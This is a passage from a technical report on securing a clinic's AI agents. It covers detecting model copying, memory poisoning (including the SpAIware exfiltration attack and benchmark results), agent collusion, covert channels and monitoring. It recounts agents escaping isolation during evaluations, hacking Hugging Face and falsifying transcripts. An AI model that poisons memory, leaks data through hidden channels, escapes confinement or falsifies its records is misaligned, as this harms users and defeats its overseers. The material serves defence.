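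Even with an accurate count of exchanges, a provider wouldn't know where to set its quota. A thief can't run a model with a tenth of its weights file, but may be able to train a useful imitation on a tenth of the answers. Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, far fewer than Alibaba's alleged total. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no minimum.

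### Finding accounts that act together

A provider has to link its customers' accounts or compare their prompts to find a group of accounts that each stay within the quota. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also describes a harmless-looking prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it in total.

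Some signals of possible theft can be detected with less information. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the agencies' advisory, including accounts that never go idle and new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum usage. All of them can also occur in honest use.

| What the provider examines | What may suggest copying | Honest use that looks similar |
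|---|---|---|
| Counts and times for one account | Use around the clock; maximum use soon after signing up | Agents that process letters overnight |
| Payment and network details across accounts | Shared cards and addresses; synchronised requests | An employer that pays for all its staff |
| Questions across accounts | The same unusual template from many customers | Practices that use the same software |

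The clinic's own 30 agents could match every row if they used an outside model, because they work at night, share a payment card and send prompts built from the same templates.

A provider can first check the number and timing of requests, and examine links between accounts only if the number or timing looks suspicious. It can also compare requests without letting staff read them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's system inserted a fixed prompt into each request. A provider could compute a keyed fingerprint of such a prompt as it arrives, count how many accounts send it, and discard the text. Changing one word would defeat an exact fingerprint. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes are harder to evade, but they reveal more about what customers wrote.

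Comparing questions works less well when the copier uses real conversations. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers, while Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions. Such requests are as varied as ordinary traffic because ordinary people wrote them. They also contained names, email addresses and company data, so a provider that reads more traffic to catch copiers would read more of these people's private information. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from resellers that had logged their customers' use of Claude, so it needed no fraudulent accounts.

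Verifying customers' identities makes large numbers of accounts more expensive. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers from handing over documents, but people without suitable documents, or with a good reason to stay anonymous, may lose access. Verification also fails when copiers use stolen access keys that belong to real companies. Anthropic says MiniMax resold access and collected the exchanges through a shell company with no obvious links to it.

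False alarms could affect many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to people copying its model, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers, so 69% of the flagged accounts are honest. An identity check would take most of those honest customers a few minutes, but a ban would interrupt an honest business's work.

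The US agencies recommend a more troubling response, which is for providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security reports that the options include limiting reasoning depth and moving customers to weaker models without telling them. In the example above, most of the people who received worse answers would be honest, and a doctor among them would have no way of knowing that the answers were worse. The copiers might well notice, since the agencies say that copiers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A visible refusal is safer for honest customers because they can appeal against it or use another service.

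Blocking accounts may also just move the copying elsewhere. Anthropic says that when it banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber-security skills of Claude Fable, a model with stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company. After the June accusation, Lawfare published a commentary titled *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

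The clinic can avoid most of this trouble because it knows its customers. If it sells access to 20 neighbouring practices, it can sign a contract with each and set one quota per practice, however many accounts the practice opens. A public service with millions of customers can't do that. Anonymous credentials could let such a service enforce one quota per verified person without learning who that person is, although they wouldn't stop people from lending or selling their access.

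## Protecting an agent's stored memory from tampering

The clinic's model weights stay the same from day to day, so a changed fingerprint reveals tampering. An agent's memory is harder to protect because it changes in normal use. A language model by itself keeps nothing between sessions, so developers add a store that the agent writes to and later reads. Anyone who can influence what the agent reads may also be able to influence what it stores.

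### What agents remember

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds preferences, notes and information from documents, such as a patient's wish for morning appointments. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for filing a laboratory report. A false procedure can do the most damage, because the agent follows it step by step. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so a malicious step can become permanent.

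An entry can get into an agent's memory in four ways. The agent may store something because of an instruction in a text it reads, or because it has general instructions to keep useful information. It may also summarise a long session when its context fills up, or turn a finished task into a procedure. Outside text can shape the entry in all four cases.

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the malicious text is in the agent's context, but an attacker who poisons the agent's memory needs only one successful write. Weeks later, the agent may load that entry as its own knowledge, without the email or web page that would show where it came from.

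### The SpAIware attack on ChatGPT

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A web page or document could plant an instruction in the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, ChatGPT sent everything the user typed, and every reply, to the attacker's server by displaying an invisible image whose web address contained the text. New conversations leaked too, because each one loaded the planted memory.

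*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the attack to three violated principles. First, the trusted computing base should resist tampering, but a stranger's web page could change the memories the app relied on as a trusted record of the user's preferences. Second, the app violated least privilege because it could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. Third, no control on information flow kept private conversations from reaching the attacker's server.

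OpenAI fixed only part of this. Embrace The Red had reported the image trick in April 2023, and OpenAI added a check on image addresses that December, but only to the web version. In May 2024 OpenAI closed a report about planted memories as a model safety issue, not a security one. Its September 2024 fix for the Mac app stopped the leak through images, but web pages could still plant memories. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* points out that these stayed until the user removed them. Nelson's *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection* describes ZombieAgent, a later attack by the security company Radware that combined memory with ChatGPT's links to services such as email.

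### How often poisoning works

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent worked through series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Each task started with a fresh context, but the agent kept the same memory throughout. The researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. They then repeated the test with text that another model had refined for each memory system.

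| Memory system | Series with a later attack, plain text | Series with a later attack, refined text | Poisoned retrievals that included a copy, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 52.3% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |

Four of the systems stored the plain text almost every time, so they differed mostly in what happened after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti kept the malicious text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent. The last column counts tasks in which the agent loaded an entry that had picked up the malicious content after the original attack, for example because the agent had obeyed the instruction and then recorded what it did. A repair that deleted only the original entry would leave these copies in place.

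Poisoning was less effective when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. In that case, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of Memora's series and in none of Letta's.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, also tested whether agents could repair their own memory. They ran 310 cases once on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the agent later caused the intended harm in 50.3%. The researchers then asked the agents in neutral terms to clean up their memory, without saying which entry was bad. Where poisoning had worked, the agents removed the malicious content 86.3% of the time, but removed it without losing legitimate entries only 56.1% of the time. A language model judged most of the results and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

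MINJA's developers said in 2025 that their attack planted over 95% of entries and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. Chen and colleagues' averages are lower. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises MINJA's evaluation for relying largely on idealised settings.

### Keeping a false account number out

Suppose the clinic's accounts agent files an invoice that appears to come from Meyer Medical Supplies. The invoice lists a fraudster's bank account as Meyer's new one, and the agent saves the number in its memory. The PAY rule takes account numbers from the supplier register, so the false entry can't redirect a payment directly. But the agent might later ask to "correct" the register, and if the change were approved, every payment to Meyer would then go to the fraudster.

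The simplest defence is to limit who may write to memory and what they may store. The accounts agent could have a memory tool with fields for a supplier's contact person, delivery hours and invoice layout, but none for bank details. The register would remain the only place for account numbers. A free-text "notes" field would undo this protection, because account numbers could be stored there.

Dash and colleagues found some evidence for strict limits when they compared two agents running on the same model. OpenClaw, which is more selective about what it stores, saved the malicious content in 34% of tests, while Hermes saved it in 67%. OpenClaw also searches its memory only when it decides to, whereas Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session. Once stored, the content affected a later session in 17% of OpenClaw's tests and 65% of Hermes's. OpenClaw's advantage may not hold generally,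 though. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which used other models and cases, complete attacks on the two agents' built-in memories succeeded at average rates of 52% and 53%.

If the clinic does let the agent store account numbers, each entry needs a source label. For a number taken from an outside invoice, the gateway would record that source and mark the entry untrusted. The trusted-action rule then stops any later session that loads the entry from changing the register.

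*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes labelling both data and the memories that store it. Every input has a tag stating its origin, and a component outside the model verifies the tag. Data is labelled untrusted, internal or confidential, from lowest to highest, and an agent may write data to a memory only if the memory's label is at least as high as the data's. An agent therefore can't write a confidential note to a memory that outsiders can read.

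Taken literally, this rule prevents leaks but wouldn't stop the false account number, because the invoice has the lowest label and its contents may move up into internal memory. The clinic also needs the separate trusted and untrusted labels from its information-flow rules. Bhattarai and Vu haven't tested their design, but they propose targets for it, including no leaks between users' memories and fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked.

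Their design also blocks writes to another user's memory or to shared memory by default. In their example, a research group's agent learns one scientist's methods, saves them in a common "playbook" and later reveals her unpublished work to a colleague. The clinic can prevent this by keeping a separate store for each user and task. Notes about one patient then don't appear in another patient's session, and a false entry in the accounts agent's store can't affect the scheduling agent. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a shared memory, text aimed at one kind of task also affected other kinds in four of the five systems, though less often. But with separate stores, agents can't learn from each other unless someone approves an entry for sharing.

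### What a signature shows

The gateway can also sign each entry when it stores it. For example, it could compute

tag = HMAC(K, text, source label, owner, expiry date, version),

where K is a key that the agent and the database's administrators don't have. When the agent asks for the entry, the gateway computes the tag again. If someone has edited the account number in the database, or changed "untrusted" to "trusted", the tags differ and the gateway refuses to load the entry.

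An attacker with access to the database could replace an entry with an older version, whose tag is still valid, or delete an entry without leaving an invalid tag behind. The gateway therefore needs its own list of current entries and their versions.

A valid signature doesn't show that an entry is true. The fraudster's account number arrived through an ordinary invoice, so the gateway would sign it like any other entry. If a receptionist mishears a patient and records the wrong allergy, the signature shows only that she entered it and that nobody has changed it since. Someone has to call Meyer on the phone number in the register to check the account number.

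### Quarantine and expiry

The clinic can make that call before the entry takes effect if it quarantines new entries from outside in a separate area that agents can't load from. A payments clerk calls Meyer, learns that the account hasn't changed and deletes the entry. If the change had been real, she would have moved the entry to normal memory, and the gateway would have recorded her approval. Checking every entry this way would bring back approval fatigue, so the clinic should require it only for entries that could affect payments, treatment or access. Other entries can stay in use with their untrusted label.

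A language model could do some of the screening. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent malicious emails and calendar invitations to five types of agent, each tested with four models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the messages, and on average about 60% of the attacks succeeded when a user later made a related request. Common injection detectors did little against messages that presented false facts or made polite requests. One detector caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of the others.

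The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, scores each proposed memory entry on seven points, including its source and whether it contains instructions. Ordinary code rejects entries with low scores, and a second model checks whether the message has manipulated the first. Another check screens entries when the agent loads them. The strictest version reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, with little effect on the agents' normal work.

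Those attackers didn't know about the defence or try to evade it. Even at a 12% success rate, a fraudster who sent ten independent messages would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰). A check on new entries can also miss those that are harmless individually but dangerous when the agent loads them together. *MemPoison* (2026) found that no single type of defence covered every stage of such attacks. At the clinic, AM-Sentry would be more useful for choosing which entries a clerk should check than for approving entries itself.

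Expiry dates limit how long an entry can do harm. Chen and colleagues describe a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the date and on 13 July sends money to an obsolete account. The clinic's gateway should refuse any entry without an expiry date. It should also give each summary the earliest expiry date among the entries it draws on, so that an agent can't keep a false entry indefinitely by rewriting it. Expiry won't stop an attack that succeeds the next day. In Yang and colleagues' longer series, attacks became less frequent over time with four of the systems, but after more than 30 tasks Letta's rate was still about 15%.

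### Finding everything a bad entry affected

Suppose the clinic had none of these defences when the invoice arrived on 3 March. On 20 March the real Meyer calls to ask why it hasn't been paid. The clinic has a log of which entries and records each session read and wrote.

| Session | Read | Wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: file an invoice | The invoice | Entry A: false account number | None yet |
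| 5 March: update supplier details | Entry A | Entry B: "Meyer changed banks"; Meyer's account in the register | Two managers approved the change without calling Meyer |
| 9 March: pay invoices | Entry C: Meyer's contact person; Meyer's account in the register | Nothing | The fraudster received €3,200 |
| 10 March: order gloves | Entry C | Nothing | Meyer received the order |
| 12 March: answer the purchasing manager | Entries B and C | Nothing | The agent confirmed the false account by email |

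The clinic can trace the damage in three steps:

1. Mark entry A as bad.
2. Mark every later session that read a marked entry or record.
3. Mark everything those sessions wrote, then repeat step 2 until it finds nothing new.

Entry A leads to the 5 March session, which wrote entry B and changed the register. Entry B leads to the 12 March email, and the register leads to the 9 March payment. Searching memory alone would have missed that payment, because the session that made it loaded only a harmless entry. The glove order stays unmarked.

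The log has to record every entry the agent receives, with identifiers and times, but it doesn't need the agent's reasoning. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that some agents load memories through a tool call, which a monitor can see, while in others the surrounding software inserts memories directly into the context. In the second kind, that software has to write the log.

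The trace can also mark sessions that a bad entry didn't affect, because an agent may load an entry without using it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, A-MEM retrieved the refined malicious text in 93% of later tasks, so a trace there would mark almost every session. If agents load only what a task needs, the clinic has fewer sessions to check.

The clinic can then undo the damage. Restoring a snapshot of the memory from 2 March would remove entries A and B, but also every legitimate entry since then. It is better to remove only the marked entries and use the snapshot to recover older ones that the agent has since rewritten. Ordinary software should do this rather than the agent, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' tests often lost legitimate entries.

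*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a test of recovery from 30 malicious entries. Doing nothing scores zero, as does erasing the whole memory. Records of where each entry came from helped recovery most, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. The same researchers designed the format and the test, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

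Rolling back the memory doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. The clinic still has to correct the register, tell the purchasing manager that the email was wrong and ask the bank to recover the €3,200.

### Deletion when the history must not change

Tracing works best if nobody can alter the history. But the history may contain personal details, such as a note that a patient brings her sister to appointments. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients and employees a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Other laws often require a clinic to keep medical records for years, but those laws won't usually justify keeping an agent's notes about a patient's habits.

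The clinic can avoid much of the conflict by leaving content out of the permanent history. The log would show that a session read entry 5107, and the text of the entry would be kept in an ordinary store that allows deletion. The trace would still work after the text was deleted, but nobody could check what it had said.

Deleting a patient's entries from snapshots is harder, because snapshots have to include the text. The clinic can encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and keep the keys outside the snapshots. When it destroys a patient's key, her entries become unreadable in every snapshot, and restoring an old snapshot doesn't bring them back. If the history contains fingerprints of entries, the gateway should compute them from the encrypted text. Otherwise, someone could guess an entry's text, such as a phone number, compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

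This works only if the clinic destroys every copy of the key, including backups. Destroying the key also doesn't remove information that has spread beyond the patient's own entries, such as to a summary of the week's appointments or the index the agent uses to search its memory. If an entry is about both a patient and a nurse, destroying the patient's key would delete the nurse's information too. Separate stores for each person make all of this easier because fewer entries mix people's data.

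Some information remains even without the key. The log may still show that the clinic had entries about a patient and when its agents read them, so the log should identify her only by a random number, and the clinic should delete the link between that number and her name. Whether destroying the key legally counts as erasure may depend on the country and on what else the clinic keeps. Deleting old snapshots as well, after a set period such as 90 days, is safer, but the clinic then can't use them to repair poisoning it discovers later.

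## Limiting what agents can do together

Separate memory stores stop a false entry in one agent's notes from reaching the others, but the clinic's agents also send each other messages. Suppose the records agent can open patient records but can't send anything outside the clinic, while the mail agent can write to outside addresses but can't open records. Neither can leak a patient's file alone, but if the records agent can message the mail agent, it can pass on the file's contents for the mail agent to send out.

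*Collusion* occurs when two or more subjects combine permissions or information to do what none may do alone. It doesn't require a plan. For example, a hidden instruction in a referral letter might tell the records agent to hand a patient's history to "the correspondence desk", and the mail agent might then email it like any other letter. The clinic's information-flow labels would block the email if they stayed attached to the text, but they don't help if the agents communicate by a route the gateway doesn't control.

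### Finding the dangerous groups

The clinic can look for such combinations before any agent starts work. It lists each agent's permissions and which other agents that agent can pass information to, then combines the permissions of all the agents in each group that can communicate.

| Agent | Permission | Can pass information to |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Read patient records | Billing |
| Billing | Write invoices | Mail |
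| Mail | Send email outside the clinic | Nobody |
| Stock | Count supplies | Nobody |

The forbidden combination is {read patient records, send email outside}. No agent in the table has both permissions, and neither does any directly linked pair. But the records, billing and mail agents form a chain, and their combined permissions are {read patient records, write invoices, send email outside}. These include the forbidden combination, which checking only direct links would have missed.

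The clinic needs only one test for each connected cluster of agents, even though thirty agents can form more than a billion groups (2³⁰). Adding an agent to a group never removes any of the group's combined permissions, so if a whole cluster is safe, every smaller group inside it is safe too.

Some combinations are less direct. If one agent can request password resets and another can read the mailbox where reset codes arrive, together they could log in as a doctor and prescribe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) handles these cases with rules of the form "these abilities together give that one". A program starts with the group's permissions and applies the rules until they add no new abilities. If the final set contains a forbidden ability, the group is unsafe.

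Spera proves that checking agents separately can't guarantee that they are safe together, and acknowledges that security researchers have known about this effect for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. This suggests that ordinary work often combines abilities, but it doesn't mean that 42.6% of tasks are dangerous.

The union test will also flag legitimate groups, since the clinic does send letters to laboratories. A flagged group needs a control somewhere along the chain, but the clinic doesn't always have to break up the group. The forbidden combinations in Muruaga's gateway are one such control, though they don't cover two agents working in separate sessions.

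### Checking the whole instead of the pieces

A filter that checks each message separately is a weak control, because agents can split protected information between messages. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the access code 1234, where one agent holds 12 and another holds 34. If each sends its half, neither message contains the code, but whoever receives both can assemble it.

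The experiment included 480 forbidden uses of protected items. Two reviewers received the same pieces, proposed action and policy for each use, but one checked the pieces separately and the other checked them together. The first let 413 of the 480 through (86%), and the second let none through. Both allowed 459 of 480 permitted uses, so the second reviewer wasn't just blocking everything.

Zhang and colleagues built the pieces for the experiment, so the 86% doesn't measure how often real agents split secrets. When language models wrote the messages, they reassembled a forbidden item in only 3 of 60 cases, and the combined check blocked all three. The agents also did poorly at the legitimate work, delivering the permitted item in only 15 of 60 cases.

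The combined check can also fail. When 15 agents each held part of an item, the reviewer couldn't identify it in 19 of 168 cases, although every part was there. The experiment let these requests go ahead. The clinic should refuse them if they would send anything outside the clinic, even though this will sometimes block a legitimate letter.

### The Chinese wall rule

The clinic can also prevent dangerous combinations. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule for financial analysts who advise competing companies. The system groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. An analyst may start with any company. After she opens Oil Company A's files, she may still open Bank A's, but the system blocks her from opening Oil Company B's.

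If C is the set of companies whose files she has opened, the rule allows her to open company d's files when

d ∈ C, or no company in C shares a conflict class with d.

Suppose five suppliers send the clinic confidential bids for an ultrasound machine, and the clinic uses agents to negotiate with them. An agent that has read one supplier's bid might reveal the price to another. Under the rule, the clinic needs at least five agents, one per supplier. The purchasing manager can compare the bids herself, as long as she leaves the negotiating to the agents.

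Brewer and Nash warn against treating each program as a separate subject, because a person could then open two rivals' files by using two programs. The clinic should go further and treat all agents that can communicate as one subject, so the five negotiating agents must not be able to communicate with each other. To apply the rule, the gateway has to record which bidder's files each group of connected agents has opened, but it doesn't need to record which pages they read or what they concluded from them.

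The same idea works for permissions. The clinic can put "read patient records" and "send email outside" in one conflict class, so that a connected group may use either during a task but not both.

Shared files can defeat the reading rule. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another works on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore allow a user or program to write to one company's files only if it can't read confidential data about any other company.

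Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that the original rule lets a subject write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. He proposes adding new walls as information moves. The original rule is more practical for agents than for analysts, because the clinic can start a new agent for each bidder and delete its context afterwards.

### Two approvers who make the same mistake

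Separation of duty also prevents one agent from completing a dangerous action alone. The clinic may want agents to act as approvers. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, distinguishes actions that every relevant party must authorise from those that only one party must authorise. A purchase may need the requester, the manager and the finance office, while any senior clinician may be able to authorise an emergency exception. *SARC* requires every party's approval by default, because a system that accepts any one approval may act before the others have agreed.

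Requiring two approvals helps less if the approvers tend to fail together. Suppose each of two agents wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve the same harmful request is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose half of each agent's failures come from a weakness that they share, so that both fail at once. Shared failures occur in 0.5% of cases, and each agent also fails separately in about 0.5%. The chance that both approve is then about

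0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) = 0.005025, or 0.5%.

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, a single agent would let through 100. Adding a second agent with the same weakness would reduce that to about 50, instead of the one expected if the agents failed independently. A third agent with the same weakness would make almost no further difference.

Copies of one model are likely to share failures in this way. An attacker who finds a forged invoice that misleads them can also reuse it, and the 1% average is then a poor measure of the risk. Models from different companies may share fewer weaknesses, but they can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same forged document. The clinic gets a more independent check if an agent reads the invoice and a payments clerk calls the supplier on the number in the register.

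### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Agents can also work together through a service not intended for communication. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened in July 2026 during its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own involvement on 21 July.

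*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

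*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

- **Complete mediation.** The controls restricted the agents' direct connections but left an indirect route to the internet through a shared service.
- **Secure information flow.** Agents in separate runs could write to and read from the same storage.
- **Least privilege.** Access that the agents needed for one narrow purpose gave them much broader use of the network.

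The clinic's booking agents are far less likely to behave this way. The models in the incident were highly capable, ran with reduced safeguards and had been assigned to hack. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Still, the clinic may have similar shared storage without realising it. Two agents that can't message each other directly can communicate through a shared folder, the notes field of a calendar or even file names. Each agent should write only to its own area, and anything meant for another agent should go through the gateway. If several agents need the same software library or price list, the clinic can give them a read-only copy.

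### How much a narrow message can carry

Where agents must communicate, the clinic can limit how much information each message can carry. Suppose the records agent may send the mail agent only one of 16 codes, such as "send the follow-up reminder" or "ask for a new insurance number". The gateway turns the code into approved text, so the mail agent never receives anything from the record itself.

A choice among 16 values carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. At 1,000 messages a day, the daily maximum is

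1,000 × 4 = 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

This holds only if the records agent can't vary anything else. If the 1,000 messages concern different appointments and the agent chooses their order, the order could carry log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits, or 1,066 bytes, more than twice as much as the codes. If the agent could also choose among 64 moments to send each message, the timing would add 6 bits a message, or 750 bytes a day. The gateway therefore has to release one message per appointment, at fixed times and in the order of the appointment list. One of the 16 codes should mean "nothing to send", because an agent that could stay silent would have a 17th value to choose from.

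With a limit of 500 bytes a day, the agent would need a million days to send a whole 500 MB patient database. But it could send a 16-character password in about 46 minutes, because the password takes only 16 bytes, or 32 messages. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has HIV, takes a single bit, so no practical limit on volume can protect it. The clinic therefore has to keep passwords away from the agents and give the records agent only the files its task needs.

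The limit should apply to the whole group. If each of the clinic's 30 agents could send 500 bytes a day to the same recipient, together they could send 15,000, and any agent that could start sub-agents could raise the total further. Companies that copy a model through thousands of accounts exploit the same weakness in individual quotas. The gateway should count the bytes sent, records opened, money spent and files deleted by each connected group as a whole. It should also cap each agent's share, so that one faulty agent can't use up the group's limit and stop the others from working.

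### The channels that remain

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak data through files or messages. It could also encode data in the amount of the bill for its services, which the owner receives, though restricting the bill's form would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Finally, the program could vary how heavily it loads the computer, and a second program could read the signal from the change in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody designed to carry information, a *covert channel*.

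Lampson thought designers could block the leakage channels they knew about, but there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. A program that could call no other program would be confined but of little practical use. Some hidden channel therefore usually remains, and blocking even the known ones can take substantial resources. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

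*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, is designed to limit covert signalling. An agent could signal through the timing or length of its output, whether it makes a call at all, or its choice between equally good phrasings. The system would therefore release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, require templates for sensitive work and cap the rate. These measures are not guaranteed to remove every covert channel.

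*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a covert channel has to include its capacity. An agent's free text has no fixed set of values to count, so the project measures capacity by running programs that try to hide data from its monitor. This gives only a minimum, since a better program might hide more. The 500 bytes in the clinic's example are a maximum for that message channel, but they don't cover channels the clinic has overlooked.

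### Reading every message or narrowing the channels

One response to hidden cooperation is to read everything that agents send each other. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, built a defence of this kind. Suppose one agent reads a patient's file, another rewrites it as a newsletter item, and the mail agent prepares to send it out. Each step looks plausible. SafeFlow handles the sequence as follows:

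1. A language model labels risky parts of the request, such as reading sensitive data or sending something outside.
2. The labels pass from agent to agent with the work, including through the rewriting step.
3. The system holds back actions that nobody can reverse, in this case the email.
4. A language model reconstructs what led to the email from the agents' messages and records of their tool use.
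5. Fixed rules block the email if protected data led to it, unless the task requires the email and the recipient is authorised.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four sets of tasks covering prompt injection, misuse of tools, risky code and harmful web browsing. The table gives average results.

| Result | No defence | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks that succeeded | 69.3% | 12.7% |
| The same, with the most effective jailbreak wording | 85.5% | 32.3% |
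| The same, with attacks adapted to hide the workflow | 85.9% | 22.7% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 95.0% | 90.6% |

Without jailbreak wording, the best of three other defences let 27.5% of the harmful tasks succeed. When SafeFlow's model used everything that had happened upstream instead of only local evidence for each step, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded fell from 25.4% to 12.4%.

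About one harmful task in eight still succeeded, and SafeFlow wrongly flagged about 5.9% of legitimate tasks. If the clinic's agents did 1,000 legitimate tasks a day, SafeFlow would raise about 59 false alarms. The test workflows had only 3 to 10 steps, so the results may not carry over to 30 agents that exchange messages all week. The reading model would also process patients' data, and attackers can try to influence the model. When Dai and colleagues planted false claims of authorisation in the material it read, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose from 12.7% to 15.4%.

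The July incident supports both sides of the argument. An operator can't read messages on a channel it doesn't know exists, but it may find the channel by reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company ran this test itself after the incident, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the people leading the response to an early-July security incident.

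Records of what agents did may also be false. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale. Anyone who relies on reading such records has to collect them somewhere the agents can't change them.

The other side, including *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, would rely on limits enforced outside the model, so that the operator has less to read. But these limits depend on finding the channels agents could use to pass information, and Lampson doubted anyone could find them all. Fixed codes are also too restrictive for some work, such as drafting a referral from another agent's summary, which requires free text.

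OpenAI is building stricter isolation, and it now also requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Doing both is reasonable for a company that tests whether its models can hack. The clinic has less reason to monitor its agents so closely, because they do predictable work and it can remove most of the links between them.

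Suppose the clinic needs only 12 of the 435 possible links between its agents. Nine of them can use fixed codes, and the other three carry free text that may later leave the clinic. The gateway can hold the text from those three links until an agent asks to send something outside, check the pieces together, and delete them after deciding whether to allow the request. The clinic then doesn't need to read the agents' reasoning or archive their conversations.

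## Keeping records that show what happened without recording everything

Even if the clinic deletes its agents' messages after the gateway checks them, it needs some record of what the agents did. A supplier may dispute a payment six weeks later, or a patient may complain about a reply. Records help the clinic detect a problem in progress, reconstruct it afterwards and identify who was responsible.

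Detecting a problem takes the least information. A counter of records opened or euros paid can trigger an alarm, and the clinic can delete it when the period ends. Reconstructing what happened takes a sequence of events with identifiers, like the log used to trace the false account number through the agent's memory. To assign responsibility, the clinic also needs to know whose authority the agent was using, which version of the rule applied and who approved the action.

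A *decision record* covers all of this. It states who requested what, under which permission, and what the system decided, without the content:

```
Time:        12 March, 10:42:07
Requester:   messaging agent, for clinician 7f3a
Action:      send_text, appointment 60412, template 3
Permission:  token 88c1, task 5120
Rule:        SEND, version 14
Decision:    allowed
```

Such a record takes up about 300 bytes, including its signature. If each of the clinic's 30 agents makes 2,000 calls a day, their 60,000 records come to 18 MB. Full transcripts at 50 KB per call would come to 3 GB a day, or about 1.1 TB a year. A disk that size is cheap, but at six bytes a word the transcripts would grow by 500 million words a day, which only another model could read.

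| Question | Decision record | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
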